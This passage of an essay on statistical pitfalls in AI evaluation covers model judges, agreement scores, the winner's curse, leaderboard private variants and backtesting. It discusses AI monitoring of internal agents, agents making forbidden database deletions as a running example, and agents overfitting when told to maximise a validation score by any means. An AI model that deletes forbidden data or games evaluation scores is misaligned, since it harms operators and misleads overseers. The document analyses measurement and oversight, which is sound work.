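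The corrected rate is right on average however bad the judge is, provided that the sample is random and the human labels are right. A poor judge does make it less precise, though. For forbidden deletions, 1,000 human labels alone would give a standard error of 0.10 percentage points. Adding the judge would raise it to 0.32, because the judge's false positives vary more from sample to sample than the deletions do. (Later versions of the method avoid this by giving a poor judge less weight.)

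When a behaviour is rare, the judge is more useful for choosing which transcripts people should read. If the company's staff read all 1,089 flagged transcripts, they find the 90 real deletions among them, so the rate in the sample is at least 0.09%. They then read a random 1,000 of the other 98,911 transcripts. The judge missed only ten deletions, so the staff will most likely find none. But they could also find none if the judge had missed about 300, so the company could only say that the rate lies between 0.09% and roughly 0.4%.

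That range may be enough, depending on what the company wants to know. Kirgis and colleagues use database deletion as an example of a search in which a few confirmed incidents can answer the question. Because the event is rare, people can easily check the flags, so the evaluator should design the scanner to miss as few cases as possible. Such a scanner will produce many false positives by design, so the evaluator shouldn't report its raw count as a rate.

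Monitoring figures published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, show how little can be learned from a raw count. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an automated monitor checked more than a billion decisions by Anthropic's internal agents in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people reviewed about 50 of the highest-priority cases. Reviewing the most suspicious cases is a reasonable way to catch serious incidents, but those cases can't be used to estimate how many of the 100,000 flags are correct or how many bad transcripts received no flag. Reviewing a weekly random sample of both flagged and unflagged transcripts would help estimate both.

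### What agreement scores can hide

Evaluators often summarise a judge's quality with a single number for how well its labels agree with those of people or other judges. Raw agreement is a poor choice for rare behaviour. In the deletion example, a judge that never flagged anything would agree with the truth 99.9% of the time. Statisticians therefore prefer measures that subtract the agreement expected by chance. One of the most general is Krippendorff's α:

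α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes minimum values of α for evaluations of AI agents: 0.67 for exploratory work (a figure taken from Krippendorff), 0.70 for scores of safety, bias or risk, and 0.80 for scores that decide deployment or legal compliance. Of the 55 papers on agent evaluation that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure, so readers cannot apply these minimums to them. Caban also judged that about 80% of the papers had a missing, incomplete or unsuitable measure. Some used Cohen's κ, which is meant for two fixed raters who both label every item, even though their judges changed from item to item.

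Caban chose the 55 papers to illustrate particular problems, so these shares don't describe the whole field. Three language models repeated the coding as a check. They and Caban agreed well on which papers reported nothing (α = 0.834), but the share of papers with an inadequate measure ranged from 60.7% to 84.4% depending on the rater.

Thresholds would encourage evaluators to measure agreement, but α also depends on which transcripts they use. Suppose the company tests its deletion judge on 500 transcripts with a forbidden deletion and 500 without. The judge misses 50 deletions and wrongly flags 5 transcripts, so the disagreement is 5.5%, compared with 49.9% expected by chance. The resulting α of 0.89 passes even the strictest threshold. On the original 100,000 transcripts, the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity, but α is only 0.15 because the disagreement is 1.0% and chance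 would produce 1.2%. A company that reported only the first test would appear to have an excellent judge while publishing a deletion rate eleven times too high.

High agreement can also result from shared mistakes. Caban gives the example of a test in which a language model plays the user. If the simulated user behaves unlike a real one, several judges can agree perfectly about conversations that would never happen with real users. Caban cites an experiment in which an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on the simulator.

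Caban develops a model from problems like these, in which validity is lost at each of three stages: writing the tasks, simulating the users and judging the results. If the stages retain 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal, the final score retains at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42%. Caban presents this as a rough conceptual bound, not a theorem, and adds that it may be too optimistic when one company's models handle several stages and share biases.

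The multiplication is useful as a warning, but not for correcting a score. Errors in a rate can also cancel. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity gives exactly the right rate when the true rate is 50%, because its misses and false positives balance. Caban couldn't estimate the loss at the judging stage for any of the five benchmark set-ups examined, mostly because the benchmarks scored results with a single fixed rule. The one that partly used a model judge had no published comparison with human labels.

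### When a different judge gives a different answer

A judge that is right most of the time can still reverse a conclusion if it makes more mistakes in one group than in another. Suppose the deletion judge's false-positive rate is 1% on short transcripts and 3% on long ones. An old model writes short transcripts and a new one writes long ones, and both make forbidden deletions in 0.1% of sessions. The observed rates are 1.09% and 3.09%, so the new model appears to make forbidden deletions almost three times as often. A different judge or prompt wording might have shown no difference.

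*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann et al., 2025) measured how often social science research would reach a false conclusion because of the language model, prompt or settings used to label the data, which the paper calls "LLM hacking". The study repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. About one in three conclusions was wrong with the best models, and about half were wrong with small models. The errors included missed effects as well as false ones. More accurate models made fewer errors but didn't eliminate them, and the risk was highest for small effects. Someone who wanted a particular result could usually get it by trying a few models and rewording the prompt.

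The study tested hypotheses about the kinds of text social scientists analyse, so the one-in-three figure may not hold for agent transcripts. But it does show that a judge's high average accuracy doesn't reliably prevent wrong conclusions from a comparison. Common statistical corrections did little to reduce the overall risk, because they reduced false findings but increased missed ones. This is consistent with the claim that a random labelled sample gives the right rate on average. When there are few human labels, the corrected rate is so imprecise that a real difference may go undetected.

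A change of judge distorts a time series in the same way. Suppose the company replaces its judge in July with a better one, whose sensitivity is 95% and specificity 99.5%. Forbidden deletions continue at 0.1%, but the observed rate falls from 1.09% to 0.59%, so the agent appears to have become much safer. A new prompt or compression method can have the same effect, and so can an unannounced update to a judge that the company uses over the internet.

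The company could avoid the false drop by running both judges on the same old transcripts and republishing the old series with the new judge's results. This requires it to have kept the transcripts, which privacy rules may forbid. It could also freeze the judge, as OpenAI did with the graders in its study of misbehaviour rates. Freezing removes one cause of false trends, but the judge's error rates can still change when the agents do. A judge tuned on the short transcripts of 2025 may misclassify transcripts from an agent that delegates its work to twenty others. Each period therefore needs its own random sample of human-labelled transcripts, even if the judge stays the same.

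### Anthropic's index of the research that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype "R&D Automation Index", which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its own models do. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint reports that Anthropic based the index on internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents. Anthropic's own models rated the work.

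The ratings use a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3, AI collaborates with people and can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, AI would find a problem, decide what to do, and develop, test and deploy a solution with nobody involved. Anthropic rated more than 90% of its work at AL3 or above and none of the measured areas at AL5.

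Anthropic wants people outside the company to see how far AI has taken over the building of AI. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, quotes the company as saying that, while the world considers slowing AI development, "the public needs more information". Anthropic had already argued in June, in *When AI builds itself*, that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development and that direct evidence has to come from inside the companies. Because outsiders have no access to the records, there is good reason to publish even an imperfect figure. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic suggests that other laboratories publish similar figures regularly. It acknowledges that the lack of a standard method and the risks of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work are obstacles.

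The error formula gives some support to the reported rise. If Claude had often mistaken lower levels for AL4, the February figure would have been high too. Because that figure was below 1%, the false-positive rate in February was also below 1%, assuming the judge flagged real cases more often than others. If Anthropic used the same judge with the same error rates in both months, the true share in August was at least 25%.

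The weak point is the assumption that the error rates stayed the same. By August, most of the work that Claude didn't lead was at AL3, just below the AL4 threshold. At that level, it is often hard to tell whether a person gave "close direction" or merely "supervised", and this is much easier to tell in work that people did largely by hand. If Claude wrongly placed 10% of the August work that belonged below AL4 at AL4, and recognised 90% of the work that did belong there, the true share would be (0.26 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 20%. The true share could instead be higher than the measured one if Claude tended to credit people with work it had led.

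The records may also have changed. Agents tend to leave more text than people do, so growing use of agents could increase AI's share of the records faster than its share of the work. Claude may also have written some of the summaries it later rated. AI's measured share also depends on whether work is counted in tasks or hours. If Claude leads nine one-hour repairs while people spend 40 hours on one experiment, Claude leads 90% of the tasks but 18% of the hours.

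METR has published the most detailed outside criticism of Anthropic's evidence on this subject, though it concerns the company's risk reports, not the index. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report that relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's staff and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. An index built from work records avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on employees' memories or the wording of survey questions. But it relies on Claude's judgment instead of theirs, so Claude's accuracy also needs to be measured.

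METR later criticized Anthropic for claiming too little. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that the public version of the August risk report understated how much development was speeding up. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed much of the change to AI. This makes a large rise in Claude's role more believable, but it doesn't confirm the 26%. Claude could lead a quarter of the work without speeding up the next model if that work had never been a bottleneck.

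Outsiders can't easily check either figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

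A blinded re-rating could test the index without publishing those details. An evaluator would randomly draw 300 pieces of work each from February and August, remove the dates, and replace the names of people and models with letters. Two raters who hadn't seen Claude's ratings would read each piece and record who set the direction, who did the work and who corrected it. Someone would reveal which letters stood for Claude only after the rating was done, and then convert the answers to levels. If 26% of the August sample were AL4, the 95% interval would run from about 21% to 31%. If none of the February sample were, that month's share would be put below about 1%. A few hundred labels are enough here, unlike in the deletion example, because the August share is large. The evaluator could also run the original prompt and several rewordings on models from other companies, to see how much the 26%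 depends on the choice of judge.

Raters who read the same records would repeat any mistakes in them, so the index also needs a test against the work itself. Observers could select tasks at random as the tasks begin and note each time a person changes the plan or repairs Claude's output. Checking against automatic records would take less work but would be only a partial test. In a separate study of its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic had a model classify sessions from their transcripts and compared the labels with automatically recorded data, such as whether the session had added any lines of code. A similar check for the index might use the number of human instructions between the first prompt and the finished work.

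Anthropic's plan to bring in outside evaluators could make both tests possible. Ghaffary reports that the evaluators' access to internal systems and data would be comparable to that of employees. They could read the Slack messages in private and publish only the sample sizes, the raters' agreement and the judge's error rates for each month.

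## How trying many versions makes a metric look better than it is

Even with correct labels, a team can end up with a misleading metric if it tries many versions and keeps the one that scores best on the old data. Each version's score reflects both quality and luck, and the top-scoring version has usually had more luck than the rest, so its score tends to fall on new data. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

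### The size of the winner's curse

Suppose a team writes 20 prompts for a model judge and tests each one on 500 transcripts that people have already labelled. Unknown to the team, every prompt would be right 70% of the time in the long run. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or 2.05 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring prompt should get about 70 + 1.87 × 2.05 = 73.8%, with the extra 3.8 points due entirely to luck.

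The gain from luck grows slowly with the number of prompts tried, to 5.1 points for 100 prompts and 6.6 for 1,000. Labelling more transcripts reduces it. With 2,000 transcripts instead of 500, the best of 20 prompts would gain only 1.9 points from luck.

These figures assume that the prompts' errors are independent, but the team tested every prompt on the same 500 transcripts. If those transcripts happen to be easy, all 20 scores rise together and no prompt gains an advantage over the others. If the errors of each pair of prompts have correlation ρ, the expected gain from luck is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so the 3.8 points become 2.7 if ρ is 0.5 and 1.2 if ρ is 0.9.

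Real prompts also differ in quality, so the winner is often better than average as well as luckier. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that covers this case:

expected luck of the winner = κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

In this formula, e is the standard deviation of each version's own error, excluding error shared by all versions, s is the standard deviation of their true quality, and κ depends on the number of versions (1.87 for 20). If s is zero, the formula gives the 3.8 points above. If s equals e, at 2.05 points, the winner should score about 5.4 points above the average prompt, and half of that lead reflects higher true quality.

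Hu and Tang tested whether trying many versions inflates a metric, using small language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions of its instruction, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of questions. After the first round, most rewrites made the model worse. When the fixed set had 16 questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Anyone who read only the program's log would have seen steady improvement in both cases.

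### Hidden choices multiply

Few teams think they are testing thousands of versions, but a retrospective metric involves many small choices. For the retry rate, the team might consider four time windows, three rules for excluding broken runs, five thresholds, four judge prompts, three ways of weighting the runs and five groups of users. That makes 4 × 3 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 3,600 possible metrics, though the team may remember trying only six. Many of the 3,600 share most of their data, so luck inflates the best result less than it would with 3,600 independent versions.

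A metric can look better than it is even if the team calculates only one version in full. An analyst might drop crashed runs because the pattern looks clearer without them, then calculate and report only that version. If the data had come out differently, the analyst would have kept the crashed runs. Each choice may be easy to defend, which makes the search among versions hard to notice.

Choosing a subgroup is especially risky because small groups have noisy scores. If a judge is right 70% of the time, its measured accuracy on a group of 50 transcripts has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, so the highest score will often come from one of the smallest groups.

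Significance tests don't solve this problem if the team applies them to each version separately. A useless metric has a 5% chance of passing a test at the usual level, but a team that tries 20 independent useless metrics has a 64% chance of seeing at least one pass. Finance has the same problem on a larger scale. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) describes a common trading rule that compares two moving averages of a price. The rule has at least five adjustable settings, and an analyst who tries them on thousands of securities can run billions of *backtests*, which are simulations of how a strategy would have done in the past. Bailey and colleagues write that researchers who publish backtests almost never state how many versions they tried.

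### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate how common flu was in the United States. Its developers built it to predict the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) figures for the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The developers compared more than 50 million search terms with about 1,100 past data points, according to Live Science's *Data Fail! How Google Flu Trends Fell Way Short*.

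Google Flu Trends' estimates were later more than 50% too high in both the 2011–12 and 2012–13 flu seasons, and too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, as MedCity News reported. Lazer and Kennedy (2014) found in *The Parable of Google Flu* that a naive baseline, the CDC's own figures from three weeks earlier, was a better guide to current flu levels.

The size of the search is part of the explanation. If the 1,100 data points had been independent, even the best of 50 million random series would have had a correlation of less than 0.2 with them. But flu rises and falls once a year, so the data contained only a few separate flu seasons, and any term that people search for more in winter would match them fairly well. The developers knew about this danger and, according to lecture notes from the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, weeded out seasonal searches, though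 that was another choice made after seeing the data.

Bad luck in choosing terms doesn't easily explain why nearly all the errors were in the same direction. Lazer told Live Science that Google also suggested related searches to its users, so flu-related searches could increase even when flu didn't. That would have distorted even a metric built on a single term chosen in advance. Lazer and Kennedy found that combining the search data with the delayed CDC figures, and regularly refitting the formula, worked substantially better than either source alone.

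### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private variants that Meta tested there leading up to its Llama 4 release in 2025, and 10 that Google tested between January and March.

To see how much luck a company can gain by publishing only its best variant's score, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. In a second trial, two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.)

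Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, replied that the two copies' scores had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was noise. This is correct, but a company exploits that noise when it picks the best of several scores. The intervals extended about 20 points either side of each score, which suggests a standard error of about 10. If 27 equally good variants had independent errors of that size, the best would gain about 20 points from luck.

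Arena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. If the variants are equally good, that figure implies a standard error of about 5 points. More votes per variant could explain why Arena's figure is lower than the 20-point estimate. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports much larger gains from a simulation, but its figures are inconsistent. It gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily. If some of that spread is real variation in quality, part of the simulated gain comes from finding a better model, which benefits users if the company releases that model.

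Arena also said that the luck fades as users cast new votes. It fades gradually if the old votes still count toward the score. For example, if a score contains 11 points of luck from 3,000 private votes, adding 2,000 new votes would leave 11 × 3,000/5,000 = 6.6 points. Calculating the score from the new votes alone would remove the luck at once.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also claims that only a few favoured companies knew they could test many variants. Arena answered that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as Arena's system could handle.

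Arena has since changed some of its rules. In its reply, it promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. In September 2025, Arena, then called LMArena, published a broader policy under which any privately tested model's score is preliminary until the model has "enough fresh votes" after release. The April 2026 version keeps this rule, still without specifying how many votes are enough, and continues to provide results for unreleased models privately to the developer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had recommended publishing every variant's score and limiting how many variants a developer could test at once. Without those changes, readers can't tell whether a high score was the best of two variants or the best of 27.

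Separately, Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference, which LMArena said Meta should have made clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). The standard version did much worse on the leaderboard, according to The Decoder. New votes on the customised version would have removed any luck from its score, but users would still have learned little about the standard version.

### Using one held-out set many times

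A held-out set gives an unbiased score for the first version a team tests on it, but not for versions the team revises in response to the results. After 50 rounds of revision, the set may work much like the data used for fitting, even if nobody on the team has seen a test case.

Machine learning researchers have broken the rule against reusing test data for years, with less damage than the theory would suggest. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) summarises two well-known 2019 studies. In one, researchers collected new test images to replicate popular image-recognition benchmarks such as ImageNet. Accuracy changed on the new images, but newer models largely kept their gains over older ones. If reuse had been the main cause of the change, the models developers had tuned most heavily on the old images should have lost the most accuracy. The other study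 examined more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build predictive models, and found little sign of severe overfitting to the leaderboards.

One explanation is that researchers mostly react to clear new records and ignore small differences. Blum and Hardt turned this into a rule called the *Ladder*, under which a leaderboard publishes a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin. Most submissions then reveal almost nothing about the test set. To keep the best score accurate, the test set has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. To give every submission an accurate score, it would have to grow with the square root of that number. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles the test set size needed in the first case and multiplies it by ten in the second.

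Allouah and Duchi show that this protection weakens when a benchmark has several criteria, such as accuracy on different tasks, and users can choose how to weight them. Many more submissions then rank first under some weighting, and each one reveals a little more about the test set. They prove that, in the worst case, a fairly small number of criteria is enough to bring back the square-root requirement.

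Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks to test whether reusing questions could produce misleading rankings in practice. They submitted thousands of random *routers*, programs that send each question to one of two language models. Some routers scored well because they happened to send many of the test questions to the model that could answer them. Allouah and Duchi then combined the routers by majority vote, using only the results the leaderboard had published. In one version, the leaderboard published a submission's task-by-task results unless an earlier submission had beaten it on every task. The combined router then ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials. When the leaderboard published only new records for the overall score, this happened in 49% of trials. Nobody develops models this way, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how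 often ordinary development produces the same problem.

An experiment with AI agents suggests that ordinary model development rarely overfits a large test set. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude-based agents develop models on eight datasets, with repeated feedback from a validation set. They then summarised each agent's strategy in 32 tokens (word fragments) and gave the summary to a new agent that had no access to the validation set. The new agents largely matched the original results. Such a short summary has room for the type of model and how to train it, but little room for the quirks of thousands of validation examples, so the original gains must have been mostly real.

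The agents overfitted when the researchers gave them the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data.

Test set size probably explains much of the contrast with Hu and Tang's results. Most of Bertran and colleagues' validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples. For a score of 70%, the standard error is 0.65 points with 5,000 examples and 11.5 points with 16. Retrospective metrics are often closer to the 16-example case. The 1,000 transcripts for the retry rate, for example, might come from only four models.

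### Splitting the data, limiting access and testing again

In *nested selection*, the team chooses the best prompt on one part of its data and scores it on the rest, then repeats this with different splits and averages the scores. The average estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the step of choosing the best of 20 prompts.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, compared ways of reporting results after an automated search for good prompts. They tested 11 language models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The top prompt scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the search method. Luck accounts for only part of this gap, because the reference is a weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts. A prompt that is 10 points more accurate gets only about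 a tenth more weight, so the gap also includes much of the best prompt's real advantage. Their nested scores give a better idea of the luck. For these, they chose the top prompt on half the questions and scored it on the other half, over ten splits. The averages were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the top prompt's original score.

Splitting old data doesn't help if the data contain few cases like the ones the metric leads people to choose. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which a fitted formula is accurate on average but wrong where data are sparse. The option that the formula ranks highest is one with sparse data, so the promised benefit isn't real, even when the data are split. A formula that predicts failures from retries could fail in the same way if people used it to choose a retry limit that almost no past run had used.

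Another remedy is to limit what the team learns from the test set. Someone outside the team can hold the data, run each version and report only whether it beat the previous best. Bertran and colleagues found that agents with this feedback did at least as well as agents that saw full scores, so the restriction may do little harm to performance. It also allows the team to calculate a limit on overfitting. With 5,000 validation examples, at most 50 tests and at most seven improvements, their formula gives 95% confidence that the final measured accuracy is within 4.7 points of the true accuracy.

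The simplest protection is to test the final version on new data. In the example of the 20 prompts, the winner would score about 70%, give or take two points, on another 500 transcripts. The number of earlier attempts doesn't bias this score, as long as the team tests only one version and doesn't return to the search if the result is disappointing. Hu and Tang found that scoring both the starting and the final instruction on 64 questions never used for selection was enough to remove the average bias from the reported gain. Any single estimate was still off by about six points, so a small set of new data can't confirm a small improvement.

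Teams can also report every version they tried, including the ones they abandoned. Registering the plan beforehand makes the list easier to check. The full list lets readers estimate how much of the winner's lead is real. If the scores of 20 prompts have a standard deviation of 2.9 points and noise alone would produce 2.05, noise accounts for half of the variance, so a reader should halve the winner's lead over the average. Hu and Tang tried this correction on the best rewrite from each round. With 16 questions, the average lead of these rewrites was 5.0 points too high, and the correction brought it to within 0.6 points of the held-out value.

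### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey and colleagues developed a way to test the search for the best version. They define the *probability of backtest overfitting* as the chance that the version that scores best on one part of the data ranks below the median on the rest.

Suppose the retry-rate team considers four thresholds and checks how often each one correctly predicted whether a run would fail in each quarter of the past year. The figures are invented:

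| Threshold | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three retries | 96% | 60% | 62% | 64% | 70.5% |
| Five retries | 70% | 71% | 69% | 70% | 70.0% |
| Seven retries | 66% | 72% | 70% | 68% | 69.0% |
| Ten retries | 60% | 65% | 75% | 66% | 66.5% |

A threshold of three retries has the best average, so a team that looked only at the last column would choose it. To test that choice, the team picks two quarters, finds the best threshold in them and checks how it ranks in the other two. It repeats this for all six ways of picking two quarters. In the three splits where the first quarter is one of the two picked, the three-retry threshold wins and then ranks last in the other two quarters. In the other three splits, only one winner, the five-retry threshold, stays in the top half of the ranking. The winner falls below the median in five of six splits, so the estimated probability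 of overfitting is 83%. It would be about 50% if the thresholds were equally good and their scores were independent noise.

Real applications use more blocks to get more splits, and 16 blocks allow 12,870. The documentation of fynance, a Python library that implements the method, describes the same steps of dividing the record into blocks, going through every balanced split, and counting how often the version that wins in one half does badly in the other.

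Bailey and colleagues prefer this to a single held-out period because holding out data uses up scarce observations, and researchers often already know what happened in that period. They also argue that a held-out test can't be trusted because it doesn't account for how many versions the researcher tried. That objection applies if the researcher keeps consulting the held-out data during the search, but not if they test one final version on it once.

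The method needs the scores of every version the team tried, so a team that leaves out its failures can make the search look safer than it was. A low probability also doesn't mean the winning version is any good, because the method only compares versions with one another on old data. If all four thresholds mainly track how hard the tasks are, one of them could win in every quarter and still give the wrong result for the next model.

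## How to test a metric on data it was not built from

Good results on held-out data are evidence only about cases that resemble those data. If the retry-rate team sets aside 200 of its 1,000 transcripts at random, it tests the metric on the same agent, tasks and months used to build it. The release decision concerns a new model, so the team needs test data that differ from the old data in the way that the new model's transcripts will.

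### What to hold out

The common ways of holding data out run roughly from weak to strong:

| Data held out | Claim that a pass supports |
|---|---|
| Random items, such as single runs or questions | The metric works on more cases from the same tasks and models |
| Whole tasks | It works on new tasks of a similar kind |
| Whole model families | It works on models built differently from those used for fitting |
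| Everything after a certain date | It would have worked on the models that came next, over the period tested |
| Another organisation's data | It works with different users, logging systems and judges |

The order is only rough. A developer's next model may resemble its last one so closely that it is easier to predict than another developer's models.

A test on random items at least catches a metric that fits only noise. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) applied this test to short versions of long benchmarks, which researchers make by picking a few informative questions. Short versions picked from a whole benchmark compared models almost as well on unseen questions from the same dataset as on the questions they were picked from. Those picked separately for each subtask did slightly worse on unseen questions.

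Kearns held out whole tasks. For each of the 19 reasoning tasks, Kearns compared the new method with a rival from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), which condenses a model's known scores into a few numbers and predicts other scores from those. Kearns's method had the lower test error on 12 of the 19 tasks, and its average error was 1.156, against the rival's 1.473. This is weak evidence that Kearns's method is better. If the two methods were equally good, one or the other would have the lower error on at least 12 tasks about 36% of the time, and Kearns reports that the difference in averages is far from significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of that difference comes from a single task, on which both methods did badly.

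A method can also work on models like those it was fitted to and fail on stronger ones. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tested methods that are fitted to other models' answers and then estimate a new model's full benchmark score from a tenth of the questions. On models like those used for fitting, most of these methods did better than averaging the model's results on a random tenth. When the researchers fitted the methods on the weakest 50% or 70% of models and tested them on the strongest 30%, all but one did worse than the random tenth. Anyone who had tested only on randomly chosen models would have picked the wrong method for judging a new leading model.

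Accuracy doesn't always fall so much on later models. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* predicts missing benchmark scores from known ones, with a median error of 4.6 points on randomly hidden scores and 4.83 points on 27 models released after all the data used for fitting. This is reassuring, but the method needed five real scores from each new model to make its predictions, and the median reveals little about the largest errors. The method also worked on score tables rebuilt from two other public collections. Because it has to be refitted to each table, this result supports the general method but not any one fitted formula. A company that wants to adopt another company's retry rate needs a stricter test, in which it applies the original threshold and failure rates to its own runs unchanged.

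The retry rate shows how a metric can pass a weak test and fail a stronger one. In this invented comparison, the team tests it first on random runs by the old agent and then on agents built from another developer's models:

| | More than five retries | Five or fewer | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent, 200 random held-out runs | 48 of 60 failed (80%) | 28 of 140 failed (20%) | 38% failed |
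| Another model family, 1,000 runs | 270 of 600 failed (45%) | 60 of 400 failed (15%) | 33% failed |

The metric passes the first test perfectly. It would probably pass on new tasks too, because hard new tasks would also cause both retries and failures. But the other family's agents often retry on easy tasks as well, and usually succeed. Using the old failure rates, the metric predicts that 56% of their runs will fail (0.60 × 80% + 0.40 × 20%). The actual rate is 33%, so the metric is off by 23 points, while the naive baseline, the old agent's failure rate of 38%, is off by five.

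In the new family, runs with many retries still fail three times as often as other runs. The team could therefore keep using the metric to choose transcripts for people to read, but not to decide on a release.

### An expanding-window backtest

Testing a metric on later models normally means waiting for them. A backtest imitates the wait by fitting the metric on data from before some past date and predicting what came next. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) did this with the benchmark scores of 38 language models:

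1. They sorted the models by release date and divided them into four groups of about equal size.
2. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the first group, predicting benchmark scores from a single property of each model, and measured the curve's error on the second group.
3. They refitted the curve to the first two groups and tested it on the third.
4. They refitted it to the first three groups and tested it on the fourth.

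This is an *expanding-window* backtest, because the data used for fitting grow at each step. In each of the three splits, the curve predicts only models released later than the ones it was fitted on. Pimpale and colleagues repeated the procedure for six benchmarks and four predictors, and combined the errors for each predictor:

| Predictor | Test error (scores run from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| PC-1, a single number that summarises the model's scores on other benchmarks | 0.068 |
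| Chatbot Arena rating | 0.080 |
| Computing power used in training (logarithm) | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

A model's scores on several benchmarks predict its score on another benchmark better than its training compute or release date does. The typical error was about 7 points with PC-1 and 15 with the release date. PC-1's lead over the Arena rating is much smaller, and with only 38 models it could easily be chance.

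We can't tell from the ranking which predictor is best for forecasting, because nobody knows the PC-1 or Arena rating of a future model. Pimpale and colleagues therefore ran a second backtest, in which they predicted PC-1 or the Arena rating from the release date or training compute, and then used that to predict the benchmark score. They scored only models at the *frontier*, meaning that no earlier model had done better. Release date, the worst predictor in the first backtest, was now the best starting point. Going from date to PC-1 to score gave an error of 0.082, going through the Arena rating instead gave 0.095, and predicting the score directly from the date gave 0.125. The worst of the six routes went from training compute through the Arena rating, with an error of 0.197.

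Pimpale and colleagues chose to forecast through the Arena rating because nearly all leading models had one. They forecast that by January 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, and that agents with a simple set-up would solve 54%. The backtest gives limited support for these figures. Some of its test windows were only two months long, whereas the forecast looked about eleven months ahead. None of the six benchmarks in the backtest involved agents. Almost all the models in it were also older than those that reason at length before answering, and Pimpale and colleagues recognised that these newer models could lead to faster progress than they predicted.

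They also didn't compare their methods with a naive baseline, such as the latest frontier score carried forward. Without one, a reader can't tell whether an error of 0.095 is good. If frontier scores had risen by only five points between one group and the next, assuming no change would have been more accurate. Backtests of other capability trends can also lack a baseline, including those of time horizons (the length of task that models complete at a given success rate).

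### Leakage

A backtest overstates how well a metric predicts if the metric uses information that nobody had at the date of the prediction. Statisticians call this *leakage*.

Some leakage happens during data preparation. When Pimpale and colleagues calculated PC-1, they left out the benchmark they were predicting and used only data available up to that point. They don't describe a similar step for the Arena ratings, which can change as users cast more votes, so the error of 0.080 may be slightly too low. Near-duplicates can leak answers in a random split. If a table lists the same model under two settings, one score closely predicts the other. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* avoids this by keeping one setting for each model and one version of each benchmark.

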